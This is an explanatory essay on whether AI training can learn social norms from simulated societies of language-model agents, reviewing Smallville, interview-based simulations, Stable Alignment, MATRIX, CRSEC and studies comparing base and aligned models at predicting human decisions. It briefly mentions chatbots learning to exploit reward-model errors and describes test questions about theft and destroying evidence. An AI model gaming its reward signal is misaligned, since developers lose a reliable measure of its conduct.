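# Learning norms from simulated behaviour: what people do and what they ought to do

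## What do believable, accurate and correct mean for simulated behaviour?

A social simulation is a computer model in which many characters interact, so that researchers can see what patterns form across the group. The method goes back to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*). For most of its history, the characters followed a few if-then rules. Since about 2023, researchers have instead produced the characters' words and decisions with large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. These characters are called simulated agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the growth of such simulations from a single virtual town to societies of a million agents.

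Some researchers also want to learn social norms from these simulations. A social norm is a rule of conduct that a group shares, and such rules might help an AI system behave better among people. Whether researchers can learn norms from a simulation depends on the standard they set for the simulated behaviour.

Suppose twelve simulated office workers share a kitchen with one sink. Over a simulated month, nine of them regularly leave dirty cups in it. Ten complain about dirty cups, some within an hour of leaving one. Somebody tapes a note above the tap, and somebody else writes a sarcastic reply on it. Then a new worker finishes a coffee on their first morning and walks over to the sink.

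The transcript is believable if it looks real, and anyone who has worked in an office will probably think it does. It is accurate if real offices are like this, which the transcript can't settle. Somebody would have to count cups in real kitchens, and might find that four workers in twelve leave them unwashed, or eleven. The correct behaviour is what the new worker should do. Most people would answer "wash the cup", but they don't get that answer from the count, which suggests leaving it.

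*Believability* is how plausible simulated behaviour looks to a human observer. *Accuracy* is how closely it matches what real people do, including how often they do it. *Correctness* applies to a norm learned from the behaviour, which is correct if people ought to act as it prescribes.

Any of these can hold without the others. If the same twelve characters quarrelled just as convincingly but only two of them left cups, the simulation would be believable but inaccurate. Someone reading one conversation at a time would never notice the wrong rate, because a single conversation can't show it. A faithful copy of a real worker who washes everybody's cups except their own would be accurate, but most viewers would take it for a software fault. A simulation could also match real kitchens exactly, and a program that copied the majority would then learn the wrong norm, "leave your cup in the sink".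 Finally, twelve identical characters who rinse identical cups in silence would resemble no office and convince nobody, but "clean up what you use" would still be a good norm to take from them, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the simulation.

### Smallville, a test of believability

Most current work builds on one experiment. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put 25 simulated agents, all running on a 2023 version of ChatGPT, in a cartoon town called Smallville. Each agent began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy, loves his family and thinks well of the old couple next door.

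The hard part was continuity. An agent piles up far more experience than fits into one request to a language model, so something has to choose what the model gets to see. Park and colleagues gave each agent a *memory stream*, a dated list in plain English of everything it perceives and does. When the agent has to act, the program scores every memory and passes the highest-scoring ones to the model:

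score = recency + importance + relevance

The program multiplies a memory's recency score by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the memory, which leaves about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. For relevance, the program turns the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It then rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and adds them with equal weight. Under this scheme, an office worker on the way to the kitchen would recall yesterday's argument about cups before this morning's email about parking.

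Park and colleagues added *reflection* because raw memories alone were not enough. When asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, a student agent named Klaus had picked the dorm neighbour he passed most often and barely knew. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the model the agent's last 100 memories and asks what questions they could answer. It then gathers memories relevant to each question, asks the model for conclusions, and stores those in the stream too. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

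The last component is *planning*. Without it, Klaus ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one, because each lunch was plausible on its own. The program has the model outline the day in five to eight blocks, split those into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes, and revise the plan when something happens.

After two game days, the researchers interviewed the agents with questions such as what they would be doing at ten the next morning. A hundred people each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of answers from most to least believable. One set came from the full system, three came from versions without some or all of the memory, and one was written in the agent's voice by a paid human who had watched the same replay. Park and colleagues turned the rankings into ratings with a method for ranking video-game players. The full system scored 29.89, compared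 with 26.88 without reflection and 25.64 without reflection or planning. The human writers scored 22.95 and the model without any memory scored 21.21, but the difference between these last two was not statistically significant.

So the machine was more believable than the human writers. Those writers were ordinary crowdworkers, and Park and colleagues meant them as a minimum standard, so we shouldn't make too much of the result. The more basic limit is that Smallville's residents are fictional. There is no real Klaus whose lunches we could compare with the simulated ones, so we can't measure their accuracy. The same is true of the town as a whole. One agent began with the idea of a Valentine's Day party, thirteen knew of it two days later, and five of the twelve she had invited came. The experiment did not test whether that is a realistic turnout.

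Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 later simulation studies and found that many relied only on subjective judgments of believability. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that evaluators overrate fluent and assertive text, and fluency is what language models are best at. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) replaces the human judge with a program trained to distinguish human message threads from generated ones. Fluent wording is less likely to mislead a program, but the program still assesses how a thread looks, and a thread can look human even when the simulation gets the frequency of everything wrong.

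Some agents in Smallville were oddly polite. Mei greeted her husband, John Lin, formally and ended their chats by telling him it had been good talking to him. Isabella, who was hosting a party, heard proposals for a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and rarely said no to anything. Park and colleagues suspected that the model's training caused this politeness. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, so it will continue an office quarrel roughly as its source texts would, including the spite. An *aligned model* is a base model trained further towards responses that people approve of. ChatGPT and nearly all other public chatbots are aligned models. An aligned model asked to play a slovenly colleague may well play one who apologises and washes up. That would make the simulation less accurate. The simulation might be more correct, but the behaviour would then reflect what the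 model's trainers liked, and twelve agents running on one model don't provide twelve independent pieces of evidence. A base model doesn't give direct access to human conduct either, since people write about kitchen quarrels far more often than about someone quietly rinsing a cup. Smallville ran only on an aligned model, so it couldn't show whether the training caused the politeness.

### A thousand interviews, a test of accuracy

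To measure accuracy, researchers need to compare simulated people with real ones. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 adults chosen to mirror the United States population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours, starting with their life story. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used social science questionnaire on politics, religion, family and many other topics. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments.

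For each participant the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the ones the person had given. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. People don't always agree with themselves, so the participants took everything again two weeks later, which shows how well even a perfect imitator could hope to do. The results for 150 survey questions:

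| Way of predicting a person's answer | Share of answers right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often quote this study for a figure of 85%. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains that an earlier version of the study divided the simulations' accuracy by the participants' own consistency, so the figure is not the share of answers the model got right. The second row of the table gives a better starting point. A program that knows nothing about anyone and always picks the most popular answer gets 59.3%. With the interviews, the model gets about halfway from there to the participants' own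 consistency, which is a real gain but a smaller one than "85% as accurate" suggests.

The interview-based simulations did worse on the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions differed from the participants' choices by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the average choice for everybody. The participants' own repeated choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. A two-hour interview about someone's life helped a model predict what that person would say about religion or politics, but not what they would do with money. In the office kitchen, an interview would probably bring out people's complaints, but it might not help predict what they do with their cups.

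A simulation can also get individuals mostly right and the group wrong. When the simulations used both interviews and surveys, their answers varied only 0.87 times as much as the real ones, so the simulated public was too uniform. This matters a good deal for learning norms, because accuracy includes how many people do a thing. The design also did not test correctness, and a simulation that repeated a participant's cruel opinion counted as accurate.

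### What a group does and what it approves of

The office kitchen has two conflicting norms. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) gave psychologists the standard terms for them in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. A *descriptive norm* is what most people in a group do in a situation, which here is to leave the cup. An *injunctive norm* is what the group approves or disapproves of, whatever its members do, and here the group approves of washing the cup. Groups back injunctive norms with visible penalties or rebukes, called sanctions, and the note above the tap is a mild example.

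Cialdini and colleagues showed that what people do can differ from what they think people ought to do. They put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car in a hospital parking garage, left no bins nearby, and watched what 139 returning drivers did with the paper. Every two hours they switched the floor between heavily littered and clean. 41% of drivers dropped the handbill when the floor was littered, compared with 11% when it was clean. General disapproval of littering was the same in both conditions, and only the evidence of what other people did had changed. When an assistant walked past and dropped a handbill in plain view, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. The researchers thought this was because the assistant had drawn the drivers' attention to the state of the floor.

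In a second experiment, in an amusement park, fewer people littered when the path had one piece of litter on it than when it was spotless (10% against 18%), but the difference was not statistically significant. A 2021 replication, which FORRT's *Social Norms* summarises, again found that dirty surroundings affect whether people litter. It also found that a single piece of litter can be enough to make people litter.

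The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms explains how the cups and the complaints can coexist. On her view, people follow a social norm because they have an empirical expectation that others will follow it and a normative expectation that others think one should. They prefer to comply *on condition* that both expectations hold, whereas someone with a moral conviction about cups would wash up regardless of what others did or thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* concludes that beliefs about what one should do match actual behaviour only when people also believe that others will conform. The office workers know what their colleagues think about dirty cups, but they can see from the sink that others don't wash up. The ten who complain need not be hypocrites, since most of them may be willing to wash up as soon as everyone else does. A new worker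 arrives with neither expectation and within a minute learns from the sink what others do and from the note what they think one should do.

The injunctive norm doesn't settle what the new worker should do. Cialdini and colleagues describe injunctive norms as specifying what ought to be done, but they define them by approval, which is a fact about a group that a survey can establish. If all twelve people in the office agreed that the intern washes everybody's cups, and scolded any intern who refused, that would be an injunctive norm with unanimous support and working sanctions. It would still be unfair to the intern, and further evidence of approval would not show otherwise.

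Some AI research also blurs the difference between what people approve of and what is right. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) apply Cialdini's distinction in Smallville, with shaking hands as an example of a descriptive norm and no smoking indoors as an injunctive one. Their program stores each norm as a sentence with four labels: its importance, its type, whether it is active and whether it is valid. A norm that an agent picks up from others counts as valid when it fits the conversation or thought it came from, has the right type, and neither repeats nor contradicts a norm the agent already holds. These checks don't test whether the norm is morally right, even though "valid" sounds like a moral judgment, so the intern rule would pass them.

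In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgments that crowdworkers made about everyday situations. They report that it makes the correct judgment in 92.8% of new cases. "Correct" here means that Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers, so the figure measures how accurately it predicts people's moral opinions. Jiang and colleagues call their approach descriptive, and they cite the philosopher John Rawls for the point that ethics must sometimes reject widely held beliefs that fail the requirements of justice.

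The word "normative" is part of the trouble because it means different things in social science, ethics and game theory. Social scientists use it for whatever a group requires or forbids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, for example, describes norms as a group's rules, which social sanctions and pressure typically keep in place. In ethics, a normative claim is about right conduct, and a whole society can be mistaken about it. In game theory, the normative choice is the optimal move, which gets a player the most given the payoffs.

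The kitchen example shows how much these can differ. Suppose washing a cup takes one unit of effort, and each dirty cup in the sink causes each of the twelve workers 0.2 units of bother, measured on the same scale. A worker who leaves a cup saves 1 and loses 0.2, so a purely self-interested worker always leaves it. If all twelve leave a cup, each puts up with 2.4 units of mess to avoid one unit of washing. In game theory, leaving the cup is the best move for such a worker, but the group disapproves of it, and an ethicist would want to know about the intern before siding with the group.

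Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers treat agreement with theoretical predictions as evidence of a good simulation. The interview study gives a reason for caution, because the simulated people in its economic games stayed closer to the choice that earns the most money than the real participants did, which made them less accurate copies of those participants.

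## Where do existing methods get their idea of right conduct?

In 2023 and 2024, two research groups developed Stable Alignment and MATRIX, which use social simulations to train chatbots to follow society's values when answering questions about how to behave. A third group built CRSEC, a program in which simulated agents form norms among themselves. All three ran on models that are now old, one of which OpenAI shut down in January 2024. But the papers describe the methods in enough detail to show what each program observes, who judges it, and at which step someone decides what counts as good conduct.

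### Stable Alignment

Developers often train a chatbot to give approved answers by first having people compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, wanted to do without the reward model because a chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. People pick up norms by saying something, seeing how others react and adjusting, so the researchers built a simulated society in which language models could do the same.

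The society, Sandbox, has 100 agents in a ten-by-ten grid. Liu and colleagues ran three grids, on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The agents discuss 9,662 questions from a dataset that Anthropic collected for training chatbots. One question is how to steal from a cash register without getting caught.

In each round, the program gives one agent a question, along with the agent's answer to the most similar question it has had before, which keeps its opinions consistent. The agent drafts an answer. The program shows the draft to the other agents, leaving a few out at random because people don't talk to everyone in a room. Each rates the draft from 1 to 7 and gives a reason. The first agent then revises its answer and stores the revision in its memory. Separate observers, all played by ChatGPT without any memory, rate the answer before and after the revision on its alignment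 with social values and on how much it encourages further conversation. The simulation stops when the product of the two average ratings no longer rises.

So the program observes the agents' answers to questions. The agents only say what they would tell someone who wanted to take money out of a register, and no agent on the grid takes any.

The agents revise their answers because of an instruction the researchers call the Sandbox Rule. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave its wording in the appendix to an earlier version of the paper: "Improve the impression left to other by better aligning your responses with social values." People in any society might want to make a good impression, even in a society of thieves. The moral content is in "social values", and the researchers supplied it when they asked the agents to rate a draft, by explaining that an aligned answer should be harmless, unbiased,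 honest and helpful, so the agents never had to work out from one another's reactions what their society valued.

The three grids produced 169,000 training samples. According to the project's code repository, *Stable Alignment*, 48,800 are rated answers for the model to imitate or avoid. Another 94,600 train it to write the kind of feedback the agents gave. The remaining 25,600 train it to criticise a bad draft and write a better answer.

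For the first and last of these groups, Liu and colleagues use a *contrastive loss*, a number that training tries to make small by separating good answers from bad ones. The program takes several answers to the same question and computes

loss = L_best + λ × Σ max(0, L_best − L_i + M × (r_best − r_i))

L measures how unlikely the model is to write a given answer, so a low L means the model would readily write it. L_best is the value for the answer with the highest rating, r_best. The sum runs over the other answers, each with its own L_i and rating r_i. The constant M converts a gap in ratings into the gap in L that training requires, and λ sets the weight of the penalties. Liu and colleagues recommend a λ of 0.2 and three lower-rated answers for each best one.

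Suppose the question is the one about the cash register, M is 0.5, and the untrained model would most readily explain how to do it. The ratings and the values of L are made up for illustration:

| Answer | Rating | L | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and explains why | 7 | 1.5 | none, as the best answer |
| Refuses curtly | 6 | 1.8 | 1.5 − 1.8 + 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Changes the subject | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 − 2.0 + 1.5 = 1.0 |
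| Explains how to steal the money | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 − 1.2 + 3.0 = 3.3 |

The penalties add up to 4.5, so the loss is 1.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 2.4. (The paper's sample code averages the penalties instead of adding them, which gives 1.8.) Most of the penalty comes from the instructions for stealing. That part disappears only when the instructions' L is at least 3.0 higher than the explained refusal's, so training makes the instructions much less likely.

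Suppose the observers swap two ratings, so that the instructions get a 7 and the explained refusal gets a 1. The instructions become the answer to imitate. The penalties are now 0 for the curt refusal, 0.7 for changing the subject and 2.7 for the explained refusal. The loss is 1.88, and reducing it makes the model more willing to help thieves, even though the answers are the same as before. In this method, the chatbot learns what it ought to do from the ratings, which language models assign by following the researchers' list.

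The training worked well by the measures Liu and colleagues chose. They started from Alpaca, a small chatbot that Stanford researchers built on a model from Meta, and compared their method with five other ways of training on the Sandbox data. The first two rows of the table show people's ratings of the answers, from 1 to 10, and the other rows show how often a model preferred the right answer.

| Test | Alpaca | Best rival method | Stable Alignment | ChatGPT |
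|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless questions | 5.49 | 6.54 | 7.35 | 7.72 |
| The same, with a bad answer added to mislead the model | 2.52 | 6.24 | 8.23 | 8.43 |
| Moral Stories (moral or immoral action) | 40% | 74% | 78% | 84% |
| MIC (rules of thumb in conversation) | 42% | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| ETHICS (duties and excuses) | 39% | 63% | 65% | 76% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30% | 38% | 53% | 60% |

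The raters for the first two rows used the same criteria as the simulated agents (harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful), so those scores show how well the training taught the model those criteria. The other four tests are better evidence because other researchers wrote them and the simulation didn't cover their topics. But the rival methods also learned from the Sandbox data, so the table mostly compares ways of learning from a simulated society and can't show how useful the society itself was.

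Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream values, and that Sandbox treats norms as fixed.

### MATRIX

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes MATRIX, in which one language model plays the user, the bystanders, the stage manager and the critic. A monopolylogue is a show in which one performer plays all the characters. The method does not use a stronger model as a rater.

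The model first answers a user's question. The program then has it invent people and objects that the answer would affect, and break the answer into steps for a simulated user to carry out. The same model also serves as the program's *modulator*, which checks whether each action is physically and logically possible and decides which characters would notice it. After each action that passes this check, the modulator also writes a criticism of any harm that might follow. The scene ends when nobody has anything left to do or, in the main experiments, after twelve actions. The modulator then summarises what happened, and the model uses the summary to revise its first answer.

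Running the simulation is slow. In one test, an answer took about 342 seconds with it and 3.5 seconds without it. Pang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on its own revised answers and on dialogue from the simulations. The tuned model answers in about six seconds without running the simulation.

MATRIX comes closer than Stable Alignment to observing conduct, because its characters do things to one another. But whether the revised answer improves on the first depends on the criticism, which the model writes following instructions from Pang and colleagues. Under these instructions, the model should judge whether an event could harm "the agent", meaning the person who asked the question, or conflict with "societal values", and reply "No" if neither applies.

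Suppose a manager asks whether to make the intern wash everybody's cups. In the simulation, the intern stays late every evening, sulks and starts looking for another job. None of this harms the manager much, so the intern's troubles count only if the model finds that they conflict with societal values. The simulation may well reveal these troubles, but it can't establish whether they are unfair or just part of being an intern. The model has to judge that from what it learned in training.

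Pang and colleagues print one complete run, for the question of how to steal money from a bank. The model plays a robber, a bank employee and a police officer. When the robber studies the bank's security, breaks in and escapes with the money, the critic reasonably warns of lost trust and financial instability. But when the employee tries to talk the robber out of it, the critic warns of financial loss and distress, and when the officer investigates, it warns of lost lives and trauma. A critic that judged each action separately would probably not object to the investigation. More likely, the model kept repeating a judgment of bank robbery that it had before the scene began.

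Pang and colleagues write that MATRIX doesn't create new knowledge but works by "activating the knowledge about societal norms already inherent in LLMs". Their examples support this. When asked about burning a car to destroy evidence, their untuned model listed methods, then added a reminder that this is a serious crime. It could already produce the norm but didn't act on it. After tuning, it declined and explained the legal and environmental consequences.

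Another of their experiments separates the model that answers from the model that runs the simulation. When both had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the revised answers beat GPT-3.5's in 41% of comparisons. Using a 30-billion-parameter model to answer raised this to 47%, and using it to run the simulation raised it to 61%. The test had only 100 questions, and GPT-4 was the judge, but the result is what one would expect if the norms come from the model running the simulation, since a larger model has probably absorbed more of them.

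If Pang and colleagues are right, MATRIX gets a model to use norms it has already learned. It doesn't discover norms in behaviour, and it can't correct a model that has learned a bad norm, because the same model would write the criticism.

In the best-known result, 35 volunteers each compared 25 pairs of answers to harmful questions, giving 875 ratings. Overall, they preferred the tuned model, which has 13 billion parameters, to GPT-4. The volunteers first read a set of scoring principles and OpenAI's usage policy, so here too somebody else's rules helped to define a good answer. The questions also favoured a model that explains its refusals. When asked about the burning car, GPT-4 said in one sentence that it couldn't help, while the tuned model wrote four paragraphs. The volunteers may have been right to prefer the longer answer, but the comparison is little evidence of how the models handle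 everyday questions where refusing isn't the issue.

### CRSEC

Of the three groups, only Ren and colleagues try to make norms emerge in a simulated community. They ran five simulations set in Smallville's café, each with ten agents and lasting two simulated days. Each run took about a week and cost more than $500.

Three of the ten agents are *norm entrepreneurs*, people who campaign for a norm. Bob is the mayor, Abigail a community volunteer and Francisco a performer. A language model writes five norms for each of them from their character descriptions. The other seven agents have opinions but start with no stored norms. An agent that sees somebody break one of its stored norms may start a conversation about it, and an entrepreneur always does. The other agent's program then looks for a norm in the conversation. Agents can also pick up norms by thinking about what they have seen, and the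 program reminds them of their norms whenever they plan their day or act.

For example, Carlos, one of the smokers, lights up in the café at nine in the morning. Tamara, who is pregnant, tells him about the harm, and he puts the cigarette out. Twelve minutes later he is smoking again, and Abigail tells him it's strictly prohibited. By 9:17 his program has stored "no smoking indoors" as one of his own norms. The next day he follows the norm and reminds another smoker, Sam, of it.

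In Ren and colleagues' work, a language model labels every norm as descriptive or injunctive. A descriptive norm is what most members of a group do, so the label should depend on the group's behaviour. Ren and colleagues count tipping as descriptive, although only half the agents favoured it at the start and some of them wanted everybody to tip. That sounds more like an injunctive norm beginning to form. The model chooses the label by reading a sentence, without a count of how many agents tip.

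Before an agent adopts a norm it has picked up, the program checks four things:

1. Does the norm match the conversation or thought it came from?
2. Is it new to this agent?
3. Does it have the right label?
4. Is it free of conflict with the agent's existing norms?

No step tests whether the norm is good. The fourth check also favours whichever norm an agent stores first. Once an agent has stored "tip after meals", the program will reject "don't tip", however good the reasons for it. Only the entrepreneurs start with stored norms, so they have an advantage over the other agents.

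Ren and colleagues report the same three norms in all five runs. Their character descriptions show where opinion stood beforehand:

| Norm | Agents for and against at the start | Entrepreneurs in favour | Result in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoking indoors | 7 to 3 | 3 of 3 | All agents adopt it and comply |
| Be quiet in public | 5 to 5 | 3 of 3 | All agents adopt it and comply |
| Tip after meals | 5 to 5 | 2 of 3 | Most agents adopt it and comply |

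The smoking rule had a large majority from the start, so its success isn't surprising. The two even splits are more informative, because each time the side with more entrepreneurs won. Tipping won five times out of five, which would happen only once in 32 cases if each result were a coin toss. Ren and colleagues conclude that tipping's success was not due to chance and that the entrepreneurs influenced it considerably.

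The researchers are probably right that the tipping result was no accident, but the entrepreneurs weren't the only influence on it. The café's server asks customers for tips. The instructions for planning an agent's day include an example in which somebody tips after lunch, so every agent's plans started from a text that mentioned tipping. When the model wrote the entrepreneurs' norms, the example norm it was shown was a ban on smoking indoors. The paper doesn't report a run with two of the three entrepreneurs opposed to tipping and the tip removed from the planning example, which would be needed to separate these influences.

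One result does suggest that simulated agents can arrive, through interaction, at a norm nobody gave them. "Maintain a healthy environment" spread in all five runs, although it was neither in the character descriptions nor among the entrepreneurs' first norms. This is the best evidence of its kind in the three papers, but the new norm is close to what the agents were given. When an agent has collected enough norms, the program prompts the language model to combine related ones into a more general norm, and in a community that has just banned smoking indoors, the result is likely to concern health.

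Thirty human evaluators later gave the system an average score of 5.63 out of 7. They judged whether the norms fitted the characters and conversations and whether agents followed them, but not whether the norms were good. Ren and colleagues write that bad norms could also arise in such a society and that preventing them is outside the scope of their paper.

### What the interaction adds

In these experiments, the idea of right conduct comes mainly from raters, critics, campaigners and the instructions researchers wrote for them. If that is correct, replacing the agents should matter less than replacing their judges.

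Liu and colleagues tested half of this by running Sandbox with only agents whose training hadn't used a reward model, such as text-davinci-002. They don't report changing the observers. The trained chatbot scored 7.31 on Anthropic's questions, nearly the same as the 7.35 for the standard mix of agents.

Nobody has tested the other half in isolation. Pang and colleagues came close when they rebuilt Stable Alignment for comparison and used their own unaligned model to give the feedback and ratings. MATRIX beat this version in 73% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the set of questions, and the rebuilt version still suggested ways to burn a car. Poor judges might explain the weak result, but Pang and colleagues also replaced the contrastive loss with plain imitation of the highest-rated answers, which could explain it just as well.

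The researchers have a good reply, which is that interaction makes a model's norms usable even if the model already had them. A chatbot may contain the rule "don't harm others" but fail to recognise when it applies. A scene with an angry colleague or a frightened bank clerk shows who would be hurt and how. Pang and colleagues make this argument against Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. They consider such principles too abstract for a model to apply reliably to particular cases.

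MATRIX's answers beat those from criticism by fixed principles in 80% to 94% of comparisons with the 30-billion-parameter model, and in 55% to 74% with the 13-billion-parameter model. More interaction also helped. Answers that drew on a single criticism won only slightly more than half of their comparisons, while those that drew on more than four won over 70%. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and whether a language model can judge such things is a separate question. A bias towards longer answers, for example, could explain the whole pattern only if its effect grew with the number of simulated events. That is possible, since more events give the model more to write about.

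Pang and colleagues also offer a proof that MATRIX does at least as well as a fixed criticism, under certain assumptions. It needs the condition

√ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^(−λ))

where ξ is the best chance that the fixed criticism has, on any question, of leading to an acceptable answer. The λ here has nothing to do with the one in Stable Alignment. It limits how far single criticisms from the simulation may fall short of all of them together. If λ is 0.1, the condition holds as long as ξ is below 0.48. If λ is 0.5, ξ has to be below 0.14, so the fixed criticism must be poor even on its best question. Pang and colleagues think the condition is easy to meet, which may be true of the weak models they used. The proof also lets the number of simulated events grow without limit.

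The proof starts from a given set of acceptable answers, described as harmless and helpful, and compares how often two methods produce answers in that set. Someone with a different view of what is acceptable could substitute a different set, and every step would still hold. The proof therefore supports the claim that simulation can help a model reach a standard, but the standard has to come from elsewhere.

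Stable Alignment allows a rough estimate of what interaction between agents adds. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with data from a simulation that had only one agent. On Anthropic's questions, Alpaca's score rose from 5.49 to 7.22 with the lone agent's data and to 7.35 with the full society's, so one agent was enough for about 93% of the improvement. On a test with prompts meant to elicit toxic language, where higher scores are better, Alpaca scored 10.6, the lone agent's version 11.5 and the full version 13.7, so one agent provided less than a third of the gain. Interaction seems to have helped little on ordinary questions but a good deal on provocative prompts.

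The judges' values did ultimately come from human behaviour, since ChatGPT learned from what people wrote and what they approved of. But that behaviour took place before the simulation, among writers and paid raters, so adding more agents to the grid doesn't add more human judgment.

Later simulations are much larger and give their agents more freedom, which makes the effect of the choice of model easier to see. In 2026 the company Emergence AI ran simulated worlds in which agents could commit crimes. *Most Dangerous AI Civilization* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the company's chart, shows 683 crimes in a world run on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 183 with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and 2 with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. A world with a mixture of models had 352. These figures are only suggestive. The post doesn't establish that the worlds were otherwise alike, and it mentions that some societies failed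 to organise and died out, which also keeps crime down. But if the models do account for most of the difference, a program that copied the usual behaviour in these worlds would learn quite different norms from Google's model than from OpenAI's.

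## Do simulated people act as real people do?

Emergence AI's worlds have no real counterpart, so nobody can say which was the most lifelike. Other researchers have compared models' predictions with people's actual decisions in the same situation. The errors often lean towards conduct that people approve of or the choice a textbook on rational decisions recommends. A program that treats such a simulation as a record of behaviour will learn a descriptive norm that real people don't follow.

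### Base and aligned models in repeated games

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested whether alignment makes models worse at predicting people. They compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game, all with several rounds:

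- *Bargaining.* Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value every round. If they never agree, both get nothing.
- *Persuasion.* Over 20 rounds, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends messages to a buyer, who decides whether to buy. The seller earns money on every sale, so the buyer has to work out how far to trust the messages.
- *Negotiation.* A buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and a player can also leave and deal with somebody else.
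- *Matrix games.* Both players choose between two options at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. People played ten rounds each of the Prisoner's Dilemma and of Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to pick the same option but each prefers a different one.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game, stopping just before the player's answer. They then looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the possible next words. If "accept" got 0.54 and "reject" got 0.36, the prediction was 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or a 60% chance of acceptance. The model in each pair counted as the better one if its predictions correlated more strongly with the real decisions.

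| Decisions to predict | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models won 213 of 235 comparisons in the repeated games. The 120 pairs and four games allowed 480 comparisons, but the researchers dropped those in which either model put too little probability on valid answers or neither predicted people even moderately well. The result held when they varied these thresholds.

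The base models' lead doesn't seem to come from prompt format. Aligned models normally see text laid out as a chat, and base models see plain text. When both got the same plain text, the base models won about five times as often, and the chat layout gave a similar ratio. In bargaining and negotiation, the base models led by 105 to 3 when both kinds of model were told to predict what a human would do, and by 100 to 6 when they were told to play a selfish character. So a researcher can't undo the effect just by asking an aligned model to be less nice.

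The last two rows of the table show the opposite result. The one-shot games came from a separate collection of 2,416 matrix games, with about 93,000 human decisions. Players met only once, so they had no history to react to, and the aligned models won 57 comparisons to 14. The aligned models also won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent.

Even in the repeated games, aligned models led in the first round of bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23). From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8, respectively. Shapira and colleagues conclude that base models are better at predicting what people do once they have something to reciprocate, such as a stingy offer or a lie about a product. They also point out that the aligned models should have lost everywhere if alignment had simply damaged them.

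The researchers list several limitations. The people played against language models, although in three of the four games they weren't told so, and in the fourth they knew only that their opponent might be artificial. Every decision was a choice between two or three options. All the models had weights that anybody can download, because developers of closed models don't release the base versions. The one-shot games came from a different dataset than the repeated ones, and the researchers can't exclude every other explanation.

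Alibaba's Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons, so the comparisons aren't independent, but base models also won most comparisons in each of the other six large model families. The use of correlation is a bigger limitation, because a model that put the chance of acceptance 20 points too low at every decision could still have a perfect correlation with what people did. The study therefore shows that aligned models are worse at predicting when people accept, buy or cooperate. The researchers' explanation is that aligned models predict too much good behaviour, but the study doesn't directly show this.

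### How training could make retaliation rare

That explanation rests on a formula from earlier work on training with rewards. Suppose developers train a base model to earn high ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of this training is

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The number β sets the weight of the penalty that keeps the model close to the base model. When β is small, the reward dominates.

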